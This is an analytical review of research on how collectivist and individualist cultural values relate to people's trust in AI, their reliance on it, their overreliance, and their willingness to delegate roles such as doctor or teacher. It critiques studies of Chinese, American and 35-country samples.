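# Collectivist and individualist attitudes toward AI authority, and their effect on trust and overreliance

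## The claim, and how trust differs from overreliance

Cross-cultural psychology distinguishes individualism, in which people define themselves by their own goals, choices and traits, from collectivism, in which they define themselves by their membership of close groups and the duties this brings. Researchers have used this distinction to explain why people in some countries welcome artificial intelligence (AI) more than people in others. In a common version of this explanation, people in collectivist societies treat AI as an authoritative extension of the self and the community, while people in individualist societies see it as something outside them and a threat to their autonomy. If this is right, people in collectivist societies should accept an AI's judgments more readily, including when they are wrong.

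### The claim as the 2024 review put it

Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela Martínez (2024) make the academic version of the claim in *AI and culture*, a review in *Current Opinion in Psychology* of studies on how cultural identity affects responses to AI. They conclude that individualists may be more likely to see AI as external to the self, and to feel that its features infringe on their uniqueness, autonomy and privacy. Collectivists may be more likely to see it as "an extension of the self", and to feel that its features help them conform to consensus, respond to their environment and protect their privacy.

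*How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences*, a summary from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela works, explains the arguments about uniqueness and autonomy. In its account of uniqueness, an algorithm reduces a person's behaviour and preferences to a few readable variables and drops whatever is unusual, so people who prize being unusual should mind this more. In its account of autonomy, Americans tend to see their actions as coming from within, so a decision made by a machine takes away some of their autonomy. People in India more often see action as a response to circumstances, so the same decision takes away less.

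Valuing conformity, by contrast, can make people more open to AI. Esade's example is Korea, where conformity suggests maturity and strength, and a procedure that applies the same rule to everyone can seem fair and good for social cohesion. The privacy argument is that individualists disclose more about themselves yet worry more about what an AI will do with the information, while collectivists keep their opinions to themselves but are comfortable with companies collecting data to improve a service.

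Some of this supporting material can be explained without collectivism. Esade notes that trust in algorithms is high in countries that have suffered a lot of corruption, because an algorithm decides by criteria fixed in advance. That is a good reason to prefer a machine to an official, and it applies equally to an individualist dealing with a corrupt office. Esade also reports that 50 to 59% of companies in India, Singapore and China have adopted AI, against 26 to 33% in France, Spain and the United States. But managers adopt software for reasons of cost and competition, so we can infer little from adoption rates about what an employee does when the software gives a wrong answer.

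The words "authoritative" and "community" go further than the review's phrase. A notebook can be an extension of its owner, but people in court don't think of the judge, who has authority over them, as part of themselves. Someone who treats an AI's answer as part of their own thinking might correct it as freely as their own first draft, whereas someone who treats it as an authority would leave it alone. Esade conflates the two ideas when it describes collectivist cultures as more open to accepting external things as more powerful than themselves, with strong religious belief as the example. That openness could lead people to treat AI as an authority, but they would then see it as separate from themselves, which is how individualists see it according to the review.

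The idea of AI authority comes from a different paper, *Because AI is 100% right and safe* (2022). Kapania, Siy and colleagues interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459, of whom 79.2% indicated that they would accept AI decisions. They defined "AI authority" as a legitimised power to influence what people do without adequate evidence about what the system can do. They saw it in attitudes such as forgiving the system's mistakes or blaming oneself for them. This idea is much closer to the worry about wrong answers than the phrase "extension of the self" is. Because the study covers only one country, it cannot show whether collectivism or something else about India produced the attitudes.

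*AI and culture* says that collectivists view AI features as protecting "privacy". *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* later restates this as protecting "group-oriented privacy norms", and the surrounding passage suggests that collectivist cultures may absorb AI more easily when it supports group cohesion. That hypothesis may well be true, but it is new in the restatement and would need its own evidence.

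### Individualism, power distance and tightness

Most research that calls a country collectivist relies on the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries by comparing survey answers from about 117,000 IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. On his individualism scale, which runs roughly from 0 to 100, the United States scored 91 and Malaysia 26. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that publishes updated scores, cautions in its *Frequently asked questions* that a score has meaning only in comparison with another country's. Researchers dispute what such scales measure, and a newer index reported by Harris (2025) in *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* puts Japan and the United States only 2.2 points apart.

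Other psychologists describe models of the person instead of scoring countries. In the independent model, the self is separate from other people and from its surroundings. In the interdependent model, the self is connected to both and shaped by them. "Extension of the self" makes most sense in these terms, because a self that is less separate from its surroundings can more easily include a tool.

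Power distance is how far people expect and accept unequal power. Hofstede built his index from employees' answers to three questions: how often staff were afraid to disagree with their managers, how their own boss made decisions, and how they would like a boss to make them. Countries that score as collectivist also tend to score high on power distance, but the two are different dimensions. France, for example, scores fairly high on both power distance and individualism. Power distance seems the more natural explanation for a claim about *authority*, and a study that measures only collectivism may attribute an effect of hierarchy to collectivism.

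Cultural tightness is how strict a society's norms are and how strongly it punishes people who break them. It could also affect how people use AI. If an employer requires staff to follow the system's recommendations, staff in a tight society might comply to avoid punishment, whatever they think of the recommendations.

### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reserves "reliance" for whether people act on that party's advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, while they can observe reliance directly. Overreliance is narrower still, and means acting on an AI's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour and also count cases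 where someone hands an AI a decision it should not make. One of their examples is a court brief whose authors unknowingly included six case citations that a language model had made up.

The opposite failure is underreliance, in which people reject correct output. One cause is algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice over equally good or better advice from a machine.

To see the difference between reliance and overreliance, suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two people each decide which to follow.

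| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 4 | 15 |
| Total reliance | 74 | 75 |
| Overreliance (share of wrong answers followed) | 20% | 75% |
| Underreliance (share of right answers rejected) | 12.5% | 25% |

A and B agreed with the AI equally often, so counting agreements alone doesn't distinguish them. But if these are yes-or-no questions, so that rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one, A gets 86 right and B gets 65. The AI alone would have got 80. A therefore improved on the AI by using it selectively, while B would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

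Agreement rates cause a second problem when researchers compare countries, because they depend on how accurate the AI is. A person who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones will accept 78 answers in 100 from the AI above, but only 60 in 100 from an AI that is right half the time. If two populations use systems of different quality, a gap in agreement may therefore reflect the systems rather than the people.

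The overreliance rate doesn't account for what people would have answered on their own. Suppose that User B, before seeing the AI's 20 wrong answers, had already made the same mistake on 9 of them. The AI then changed B's mind on only 6 of the 11 questions B had started out getting right. That is still a poor record, at 55%, but B's overreliance rate of 75% mixes deference with not knowing the subject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten scored people only on whether they ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Another ten also took account of the person's first answer, to isolate the cases where advice and judgment had conflicted. The second method is much safer for comparing cultures, since groups can differ in how well they know the material.

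### How loosely trust and reliance go together

Trust predicts reliance somewhat, and sometimes not at all. This limits what trust surveys, which are cheap and exist for many countries, can show about reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the relationship as non-linear: trust influences people's intention to rely on a system, but they also act to save time, reduce their workload, avoid risk or find out what the system can do.

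The contrast is sharp in a study of fact-checking on messaging apps, *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), which asked about the government of Singapore, news outlets and AI as fact-checkers. Participants reported the most trust in the government and the least in AI. Their behaviour ran in exactly the reverse order, with mean adherence of 0.68 to labels from AI, 0.61 to those from news outlets and 0.58 to those from the government. A pollster and an experimenter working with these same people would have come to opposite conclusions about the standing of AI among them. (Adherence is a measure of reliance. Turning it into overreliance would take a separate count of the wrong labels that people accepted.)

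Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, suggest a reason for such gaps. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI constantly despite distrusting it, because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would judge them. Eight students are far too few to show how common this is, but the mechanism is relevant to the cultural claim. Where losing face before a teacher or a boss is especially painful, people might turn to AI more often without granting it any authority.

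Some evidence does link trust to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and intention to believe correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. But the same study reports negative correlations within its separate conditions, including −0.35 among people who saw no explanation. Both results can be correct if the conditions that raised trust also raised agreement, while the more trusting people within each condition agreed less. The discrepancy could also be a reporting error. Either way, the positive figure deserves little weight.

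General dispositions seem to predict reliance even less well. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people's general propensity to trust, measured as a personality trait, did not predict their reliance on AI assistance. Cultural values are also general dispositions, and they are less closely related to the task than a propensity to trust, so these results suggest that cultural values may not predict reliance either.

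### The chain the claim needs

To get from collectivism to the acceptance of wrong answers, several things have to be true in sequence:

country → personal values → authority granted to AI → trust → reliance → reliance on wrong output

Most studies test one link, and a result about one link does not establish the next. The link from country to personal values is already uncertain. If average opinions of AI are warmer in countries with low individualism scores, it does not follow that the more collectivist people within each country have the warmer opinions. Inferring this is the ecological fallacy. Even *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*, a page on the Hofstede website, cautions that culture data are about countries and that readers should always look at more immediate factors too, such as recent history and who was involved.

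Collectivist values could instead make people less deferential to AI authority. *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations* takes the usual view that collectivists are loyal to their group and concerned for its welfare, and derives from it the hypothesis that they will be more likely to question an AI recommendation they perceive as biased. This seems at least as reasonable as predicting deference, because loyalty to a group produces deference to AI only if people regard the AI as on the group's side.

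Writers often make several inferences at once. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) goes in one sentence from the finding that people in Asian countries more often see AI as beneficial to society to the existence of "AI authority", which it describes as a tendency to overestimate what AI can do. But a person can think AI is good for society and still check every answer it gives.

Every link in the chain could also be real and the effect of country on overreliance still be negligible, because correlations don't necessarily carry over from one link to the next. If A correlates with B at 0.425, and B with C at 0.425, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere from −0.64 to 1. It is guaranteed to be positive only when the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.36. Even in a favorable case, where each variable affects only the next one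 and the relationships are linear, the correlations multiply, so five links of 0.425 each would leave an overall correlation of about 0.014, too small for most experiments to detect.

If an experiment found that people in one country follow more wrong answers than people in another, that would not show that collectivism was the cause either. The difference could also come from power distance, knowledge of the subject, experience with AI, the quality of the system in the local language, or how much participants cared about being right. To single out collectivism, researchers would have to give people in several countries the same mixture of right and wrong AI answers, record what each person thought before seeing them, measure each person's values directly, and check whether the more collectivist people within each country were more likely to switch to the wrong answers.

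## What Chinese and American respondents want from AI, and how far they trust it

If people in collectivist societies see AI as an extension of the self, they should want a different kind of AI than individualists do. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, using two online surveys of Chinese, European American and African American adults. They reasoned that people with an independent model of the self would see AI as part of an inert background, something to control and keep out of the way, while people with an interdependent model might welcome an AI that acts on them in return.

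### What people want from an ideal AI

Ge and colleagues ran a pilot survey to check whether the three groups differ in this way. They analysed answers from 373 people, who chose the picture closest to their ideal from a set of seven. Each picture showed a person and an environment with two arrows between them, sized to show how strongly each influenced the other. The pictures ranged from an environment that strongly influences the person (scored 1) to a person who strongly influences the environment (scored 7). Chinese respondents averaged 3.62, African Americans 4.20 and European Americans 4.47. Group membership accounted for 7% of the variation in answers (η² = 0.07).

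The Chinese respondents more often wanted the environment to influence the person. But all three averages lie within half a point of the midpoint, so no group came near to wanting influence in one direction only. The survey also defined "environment" broadly, as physical objects, other people, social norms and cultural ideas. Someone who wants guidance from parents and custom would choose the same picture as someone who wants guidance from a device.

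In their main survey, Ge and colleagues analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese respondents. Each person read about one of six future AI systems, chosen at random. The six systems respectively managed a home, looked after people's well-being, analysed team meetings, helped people learn, monitored endangered species and caught errors on an assembly line. Respondents then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to have control over what the AI does, and how important it was to feel a connection with it.

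Chinese respondents averaged 3.72 on control, African Americans 4.08 and European Americans 4.21 (η² = 0.05). On connection the order reversed and the gaps were wider, with averages of 3.81 for Chinese respondents, 3.13 for African Americans and 2.61 for European Americans (η² = 0.17). The claim about threatened autonomy is mostly about control, where culture made the least difference. Chinese respondents still rated control well above the midpoint. They wanted control and connection about equally, while European Americans wanted control much more than connection.

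Wanting a connection with an AI also differs from seeing it as an extension of the self, since people feel connected to their friends, who are separate people. The result fits wanting a relationship with something separate at least as well as it fits seeing the AI as part of oneself.

The largest cultural difference was on a nine-item measure of what Ge and colleagues call "capacities to influence", the qualities that would make an AI an active force in people's lives. Each item offered two descriptions of an ideal AI. The more passive one scored 1 and the more active one scored 2, so an average of 1.24 means people chose the active description 24% of the time. The table gives this percentage for each group.

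| Active description of the ideal AI | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Keeps up a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| Takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| Has a tangible form, such as a body | 28% | 34% | 66% |
| Has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
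| Acts with spontaneity | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| Behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| Interacts with people on terms made by AI | 20% | 20% | 52% |
| Average of the nine | 24% | 36% | 68% |

Group membership accounted for 33% of the variation in the overall score, a very large effect for a survey of this kind. Answers to the nine items were also consistent with one another (α = 0.86, where 1 is perfect consistency). On their face, these results strongly support the idea that Chinese respondents are more comfortable with an AI that acts on them.

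The items' relevance to authority is much less clear. An AI could have feelings, need care, act spontaneously and take part in social situations without people deferring to its judgment. The last item, about an AI that sets the terms on which it deals with people, comes closest to authority. Chinese and European American respondents differed least on that item, by 32 percentage points, and Chinese respondents split almost evenly on it. The two groups differed most, by 58 points, on whether an AI should have feelings.

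The survey also asked about an ideal future AI, so respondents could imagine a system that works well. None of them saw an AI give an answer, right or wrong. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether these stated preferences predict how people actually interact with AI.

### Whether the model of the self explains the preferences

Ge and colleagues ran an exploratory mediation analysis comparing only the Chinese and European American respondents. This method estimates how much of the difference between two groups is statistically accounted for by other measured variables. The importance of control accounted for 0.17 standardised units of the difference in the nine-item score, and the importance of connection for 0.39, while 0.71 was due to neither. Together, the two variables accounted for about 44% of the difference.

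This supports the theory less than it may seem to. All three variables are opinions about AI that people gave in the same questionnaire, and someone who wants an AI with feelings is likely to say that connection matters too. More importantly, the main survey did not include the arrow pictures from the pilot, so it cannot show whether the people who want their environment to influence them are also the ones who want an active AI. The Chinese group scored higher on both, but inferring a link within individuals from that group difference would be the ecological fallacy again.

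The samples also differed in age, gender and attentiveness. The Chinese respondents were on average about nine years younger than the European Americans, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. A third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with about one in ten European Americans. The cultural differences remained when Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and the results were the same when they included the people who had failed the checks. These factors are therefore unlikely to explain the cultural differences, though others that nobody measured might.

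A national average can hide differences between American groups. African Americans did not differ significantly from European Americans on control. On connection, they fell between European Americans and Chinese respondents, differing from European Americans by 44% as much as Chinese respondents did. They also fell between the two groups on the nine-item score, but they matched European Americans exactly on letting AI set the terms.

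Ge and colleagues had predicted in-between results for African Americans, because earlier research suggests that they draw on both models of the self. *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024), a summary from Stanford HAI, the institute that funded the work, links this to switching between mainly independent settings and predominantly Black ones, which are often more interdependent. But this explanation is hard to square with the pilot, in which African Americans did not differ significantly from European Americans in how they wanted the person and the environment to influence each other. In the main survey, they wanted more connection with AI than European Americans did. A pilot with about 120 people per group could easily have missed a small difference, but if the model of the self drives what people want from AI, two groups with similar models should want similar things.

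### Where AI ranks among friends, relatives and strangers

*Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) measured how far people trust AI, which is separate from how close they want it to be. The analysis covered 289 people in China and 288 in the United States, all aged 18 to 50 and recruited through online survey platforms. They rated the trustworthiness of six kinds of people and two kinds of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. "Embodied" AI meant machines with a physical form, such as robot vacuum cleaners and drones, and "disembodied" AI meant software such as chatbots.

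| Average trust (1 to 5) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Close others (family, familiar relatives, close friends) | 4.53 | 4.37 |
| Embodied AI | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| Disembodied AI | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Intermediate others (unfamiliar relatives, ordinary friends) | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |

Zhang and colleagues found that people in both countries trusted AI less than they trusted those close to them and more than they trusted strangers. They also trusted it more than an intermediate group of ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives, except that Americans trusted disembodied AI about as much as this group. The results supported neither of the researchers' predictions, which were that Chinese respondents would trust embodied AI about as much as close or intermediate people, and that Americans would trust it about as much as strangers.

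Both groups ranked their trust in the same order, but Chinese respondents' trust in AI was closer to their trust in close others. They placed embodied AI 64% of the way up from intermediate to close others, and disembodied AI 50% of the way up. Americans placed them 22% and 4% of the way up. Chinese respondents trusted both kinds of AI about 0.6 points more than Americans did, roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. A general tendency to give higher ratings can't explain this, because the two samples rated intermediate others and strangers almost identically. Education might explain some of the difference, since 96% of the Chinese respondents had gone beyond junior college, compared with 71% of the Americans.

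This ranking may support the idea of AI as a member of the community, but it does so for both countries. Chinese respondents trusted a machine more than their own distant relatives, and Americans placed embodied AI above ordinary friends. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people in both countries may perceive AI as a "moderately close" social partner. If ranking above acquaintances is enough to make AI a member of the community, then the two cultures differ only in degree.

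I doubt that the ranking measures membership at all, because the question didn't specify what people were trusting each target to do. People trust a vacuum cleaner to vacuum and a friend to keep a secret. A pocket calculator would probably score higher than most cousins on a scale like this, though no one considers it family.

The correlations are a better guide to whether respondents counted AI as part of their community. If they did, those who trust their community more should also trust AI more. In the Chinese sample, trust in close others and trust in intermediate others correlated at 0.69. Trust in intermediate others correlated with trust in embodied AI at only 0.31 and with trust in disembodied AI at 0.18, or about 10% and 3% of the variation. The American correlations with AI were similarly weak, at 0.17 and 0.24. Respondents in both countries seem to have based their trust in AI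 largely on something other than trust in their community.

### Whether trust in AI forms in the same way as trust in people

Two people can give AI the same rating for different reasons, so Zhang and colleagues also compared how trust forms. One theory holds that computers are social actors, to which people apply the habits they have learned with other humans. A rival theory holds that people keep a separate set of expectations for machines. To decide between them, Zhang and colleagues modelled a chain that should apply to trust in humans:

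experience of being deceived → lower general willingness to trust → lower trust in a particular target

The researchers also tested a parallel path through willingness to take risks, and allowed the last link in each path to vary with how honest people thought their society was. If people trust AI the way they trust humans, the same chain should appear for AI.

In the Chinese sample, experience of deception was linked to lower trust in embodied AI through lower willingness to trust. Each extra point of deception experience went with a score 0.53 lower on willingness to trust, and each point of willingness to trust went with 0.06 more trust in embodied AI. The indirect effect, the product of the two, was about −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.050 to −0.017). The same pattern held for all three groups of people but not for disembodied AI, where the interval included zero. In the American sample,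 it held for neither kind of AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese respondents probably evaluate embodied AI as they evaluate people, while Americans treat AI as a tool whether or not it has a body.

The chain may also exist among Americans but have gone undetected. The four questions on willingness to trust were only weakly correlated with one another in the American sample (α = 0.26, against 0.72 in the Chinese one), so the American score is mostly noise. The score still predicted how much Americans trusted other people, which suggests that it measured something. But its estimated effect on their trust in embodied AI was 0.02 with a standard error of 0.09, so the true effect could be nearly 0.2, not far below the 0.23 estimated for close others.

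The link between deception experience and trust among Chinese respondents is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues had data on how often people used AI for only 146 of these respondents. When they controlled for use in this group, deception experience was no longer significantly related to trust in either kind of AI. A smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect, but the estimates also shrank, from −0.06 to −0.03 for embodied AI and from −0.08 to −0.01 for disembodied AI. The role of perceived honesty also disappeared in this group.

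Chinese respondents trusted AI with a physical form 0.18 points more than AI without one, and Americans trusted it 0.20 points more, so there is no sign in the trust ratings that bodies matter more in China. The instructions may have blurred the distinction, because they listed smart speakers as embodied but Tmall Genie, the assistant in Alibaba's smart speakers, as disembodied. When Zhang and colleagues used a longer questionnaire about AI in general, the chain through willingness to trust appeared in China but not in the United States. The evidence for a difference between countries therefore seems somewhat stronger than the evidence for a difference between robots and chatbots.

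### Whether collectivism raises trust in people

Neither study measured how collectivist its respondents were. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether collectivism makes people more trusting in general. If it does, that trust might extend to AI.

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that a collectivist society "produces security but destroys trust". Members of a close-knit group watch each other and punish cheats, so they can count on cooperation without having to trust anyone's character. People who have relied on this protection are wary of strangers because it doesn't extend outside the group. Huff and Kelley (2003) built on this theory in *Levels of Organizational Trust in Individualist Versus Collectivist Societies*. They surveyed 1,282 bank managers in six Asian societies and the United States and found that collectivism was associated with a lower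 general tendency to trust.

Westjohn, Magnusson and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Propensity Across Cultures*, reached the opposite conclusion. Among 6,326 students from 36 countries, those from more collectivist countries agreed more that most people are honest and keep their promises. The relationship held with three different sets of country scores, and cultural tightness did not predict trust. (Power distance did, when they added it in a side analysis, but it correlates so strongly with collectivism that they left it out of the main one.)

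Westjohn and colleagues then studied individuals instead of countries. In a trust game, 185 American business students each received $10 in play money, with a chance of a real payout, and could send any part of it to an unknown partner. The experimenter tripled whatever they sent, and the partner could return some or nothing. The students sent $6.94 on average, and those who scored higher on a collectivism scale tended to send more, by 34 cents per point. In a further experiment, some people wrote about what they shared with family and friends and about a sacrifice they had made for a group. Others wrote about what made them unique and a goal they had reached alone. Writing about family, friends and the group raised trust from 3.23 to 3.75 among 100 Americans and from 3.40 to 3.68 among 106 Chinese participants.

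Westjohn and colleagues attribute this to social projection, the tendency to assume that other people are like oneself. Someone who cares about the group assumes that others do too, and so expects them to behave well. For this to apply to AI, people would have to project concern for the group onto a machine. People who picture an AI with feelings may do this, but the study did not cover AI. Its closest test was an experiment with advertisements for a fictitious insurance company. Those with collectivist messages raised trust in the firm through viewers' own collectivism and general trust, but only by 0.02 points.

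Part of the disagreement comes from what respondents take "most people" to mean. Researchers distinguish how much people trust (the level of trust) from how wide a circle they have in mind (its radius). Van Hoorn (2015), in *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius*, analysed answers from up to 44,845 people in 36 countries and found a wider radius in individualist cultures than in collectivist ones. Delhey and colleagues estimated the radius in 51 countries. According to *Determinants of Trust*, a study of elementary school classrooms, they found that "most people" meant a much narrower circle in Confucian countries and a wider one in high-income countries. Some of the apparent cultural difference may therefore be due to wealth.

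This weakens the 36-country survey in particular, because its questions also asked about "most people". A respondent who pictures relatives and classmates will sound more trusting than one who pictures the whole population. The trust game avoids this problem by using an unknown partner, but all its players were at one American university. I think there is reasonably good evidence that collectivist values can raise trust within a country, but poor evidence that collectivist *countries* trust strangers more.

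The dispute may not matter much for AI. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between Chinese and American trust in strangers. The drop in trust from close others to strangers was also similar, at 2.19 points in China and 2.08 in the United States. Chinese respondents did trust AI more, and since the two groups had similar trust in other people, the reason probably has to do with AI specifically.

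### Religion, animism and exposure to robots

*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) offers explanations of this kind, which don't depend on how people see the self. The first is religious history. Animism, the belief that spirits or minds inhabit non-human things, was probably widespread in early societies everywhere. Yam and colleagues argue that Buddhism and Shinto kept more of it, while Christianity and later Western philosophy set humans apart as the only beings with real minds and worth. People raised with a more animist outlook can see a robot as part of the natural world, like rivers and mountains, while people raised to set humans apart are more likely to see it as an outsider and, if it is clever, as a threat to humanity's special position.

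Their other explanation is exposure. Japanese children grow up with Astro Boy and Doraemon, robots who help people, while American audiences see *The Terminator*. The Japanese government has promoted robots as a way to make up for a shrinking workforce. People in much of East Asia may also encounter more robots in daily life, and people often come to like things as they become familiar.

These accounts overlap with the self-model account, since a tradition that sees spirits in objects may also teach that people and their surroundings are connected. But they lead to different predictions. If the model of the self matters, attitudes to AI should depend on how interdependent each person is, whatever their religion. If animism matters, attitudes should depend on how readily people attribute minds to things. If exposure matters, differences between countries should shrink when researchers compare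 people with similar experience of AI.

The exposure account fits the data from Ge and colleagues poorly. Their Chinese respondents reported the least familiarity with AI of the three groups, at 2.83 out of 5, against 3.09 for European Americans and 3.35 for African Americans. Familiarity did not correlate with the nine-item score. It had slight positive correlations with both wanting control and wanting connection, so more familiar respondents didn't lean towards one kind of relationship with AI. Respondents rated their own familiarity, though, and knowing AI software is not the same as growing up with friendly robots in comics. Still, according to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, a news report on a study by Folk, Wu and Heine, exposure also did not fully account for the cultural differences in how people felt about hypothetical conversations with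 chatbots.

Studies of robots are similarly mixed. Yam and colleagues cite one in which Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did, and another in which Spanish parents were more negative about teaching robots than Korean or Japanese parents. But they also cite a comparison in which Japanese and American participants both preferred humans to robots and associated robots with weapons. The Japanese participants had seen more robots, but exposure can also teach people what robots do badly. In another study, Japanese and European participants feared robots about equally, and the Japanese had met fewer in person.

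Animism fits some of the results better. The widest gap on the nine items was over whether an ideal AI should have feelings, as one would expect if Chinese respondents found it easier to imagine a mind in a machine. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) compared Korea and Japan with Germany and the United States. According to Ge and colleagues, it found a more human-centred view of a robot's mind in the two Western countries. But much of the argument from religion is about Shinto, a Japanese tradition, and the surveys in this section took place in China. Differences in religion or film also don't easily explain why almost twice as many African Americans as European Americans wanted an AI with feelings, since both groups live in the same largely Christian country and watch the same films.

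Yam and colleagues concede that most of the mechanisms they propose remain untested. Even if animism is the right explanation, it might not lead people to accept an AI's answers. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants rated a service robot as more human-like and warmer than American participants did, but the two groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was. Warmth might make people enjoy a robot's company, but perceived competence presumably matters more when they decide whether to believe its answer to a factual question.

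## Willingness to hand social roles to AI around the world

People can trust an AI to answer questions without wanting it to teach their children. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) distinguish accepting AI, which means being willing to use it, from delegating to it, which means giving up authority in a role that calls for empathy or judgement. Willingness to delegate is more closely related to AI authority than general trust is, so a gap in delegation between collectivist and individualist countries would be better evidence that their attitudes toward AI authority differ than a gap in general trust.

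### Four roles in 35 countries

The data come from the 2023 Global Digital Wellbeing Survey, which Ithra, a cultural centre in Saudi Arabia, ran with the consultancy PSB Insights. They surveyed 35,018 adult internet users in 35 countries between July 26 and August 29, 2023. ChatGPT had come out less than a year earlier, so many respondents were probably judging services they had never tried. Yankouskaya and colleagues dropped 4,024 people who had completed less than half of the survey and analysed the other 30,994.

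Respondents read one statement about each of four roles and said whether they strongly or somewhat agreed or disagreed with it. The researchers counted either kind of agreement as willingness to delegate.

| Role | What a willing respondent agreed to | Average of 35 countries | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Use an AI companion for support in day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
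| Mental-health advisor | Use a service such as a chatbot to talk through a minor mental health challenge | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| Teacher | Let an AI teach their child | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
| Doctor | Let an AI doctor diagnose them | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

Agreeing with these statements would give AI very different amounts of authority. A companion that helps with daily tasks is close to what most people would call an assistant, and someone who talks through a minor problem with a chatbot can still ignore its advice. Only agreeing with the teacher and doctor statements clearly gives AI authority, and even a person who accepts an AI diagnosis might ask a human for a second opinion. Bournemouth University, where Yankouskaya works, said in a press release that three quarters of respondents would use an AI chat tool "as a companion and a friend", but the statement was about help with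 tasks and did not mention friendship.

The gap between the countries most and least willing to give AI a role was 53 percentage points for mental-health advisor, 53 for teacher, 46 for doctor and 38 for companion. If deference to authority explained these differences, the gaps should be largest for the doctor and the teacher. But the gap for the mental-health advisor, the chatbot that people could most easily ignore, was as large as the gap for the teacher and larger than the gap for the doctor.

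### How much of the difference lies between countries

Yankouskaya and colleagues used a multilevel logistic regression to separate personal from national differences. The regression models the odds that a person agrees with a statement, adjusting for gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information. It also gives each person and each country a separate baseline. A country's baseline shows how willing its people are to hand social roles to AI, compared with people elsewhere who have the same measured traits.

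The country baselines had a standard deviation of 0.736 on the log-odds scale, so the odds of agreeing are about twice as high (e^0.736 ≈ 2.1) in a country one standard deviation above average as in an average country. For a man with average scores on everything else, this raises the probability of accepting an AI doctor from 49% to about 67%. The highest and lowest countries differed by nearly 30 percentage points after the adjustment.

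People within the same country differed from one another much more than countries did. Yankouskaya and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.52, which combines differences between countries with differences between people. Their published figures imply that countries account for about 8% of the variation that the measured traits leave unexplained, people within countries for about 44%, and differences in how the same person answered about different roles for the rest. A gap of 30 points is compatible with a share of 8% because the gap compares the two most extreme of the 35 countries. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, found that national differences accounted for a similar share of the variation in attitudes, about 5 to 7%, in a 2024 survey of 29 countries.

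Trust in online information mattered most among the personal traits. People who were one standard deviation more trusting had 66% higher odds of accepting an AI doctor and 61% higher odds of accepting an AI teacher. (The paper describes the trust scale as running from 1 for complete distrust to 5 for complete trust, but then describes higher scores as meaning less trust. The second description is presumably a mistake, since India, Egypt and China have the highest average scores and France and Italy the lowest.) Women were less willing than men to accept AI in all four roles, by 14.5 points for the doctor.

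Adding the personal traits to the model reduced the variance between countries by 28%. Culture may explain some of that reduction, because it could influence how far people trust what they read online. The remaining variance includes the effects of everything that differs between countries and was not in the model, such as income and the quality of institutions, so it isn't a measure of culture either.

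Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were among the most willing countries after adjustment, and France, Sweden and the United Kingdom were among the least. Mexico, Brazil and South Korea fell in between. This broadly fits the claim. France has fairly high power distance, so its reluctance is easier to explain by individualism than by attitudes to hierarchy. But the pattern does not hold among the less individualist countries. India scored 48 for individualism on Hofstede's original scale, Mexico 30 and South Korea 18, yet India was the most willing of the three.

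Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that reducing these contrasts to collectivism and individualism "risks oversimplification." One alternative they suggest is cultural tightness, or how strict a society's norms are. People in a tight society may find it more legitimate for a system to decide by formal rules, while people in a looser one may want to leave room for a professional's discretion. South Korea is also hard to explain this way, because researchers usually class it as both tight and collectivist. The model included no measure of a country's tightness or collectivism, so it did not test any of these explanations.

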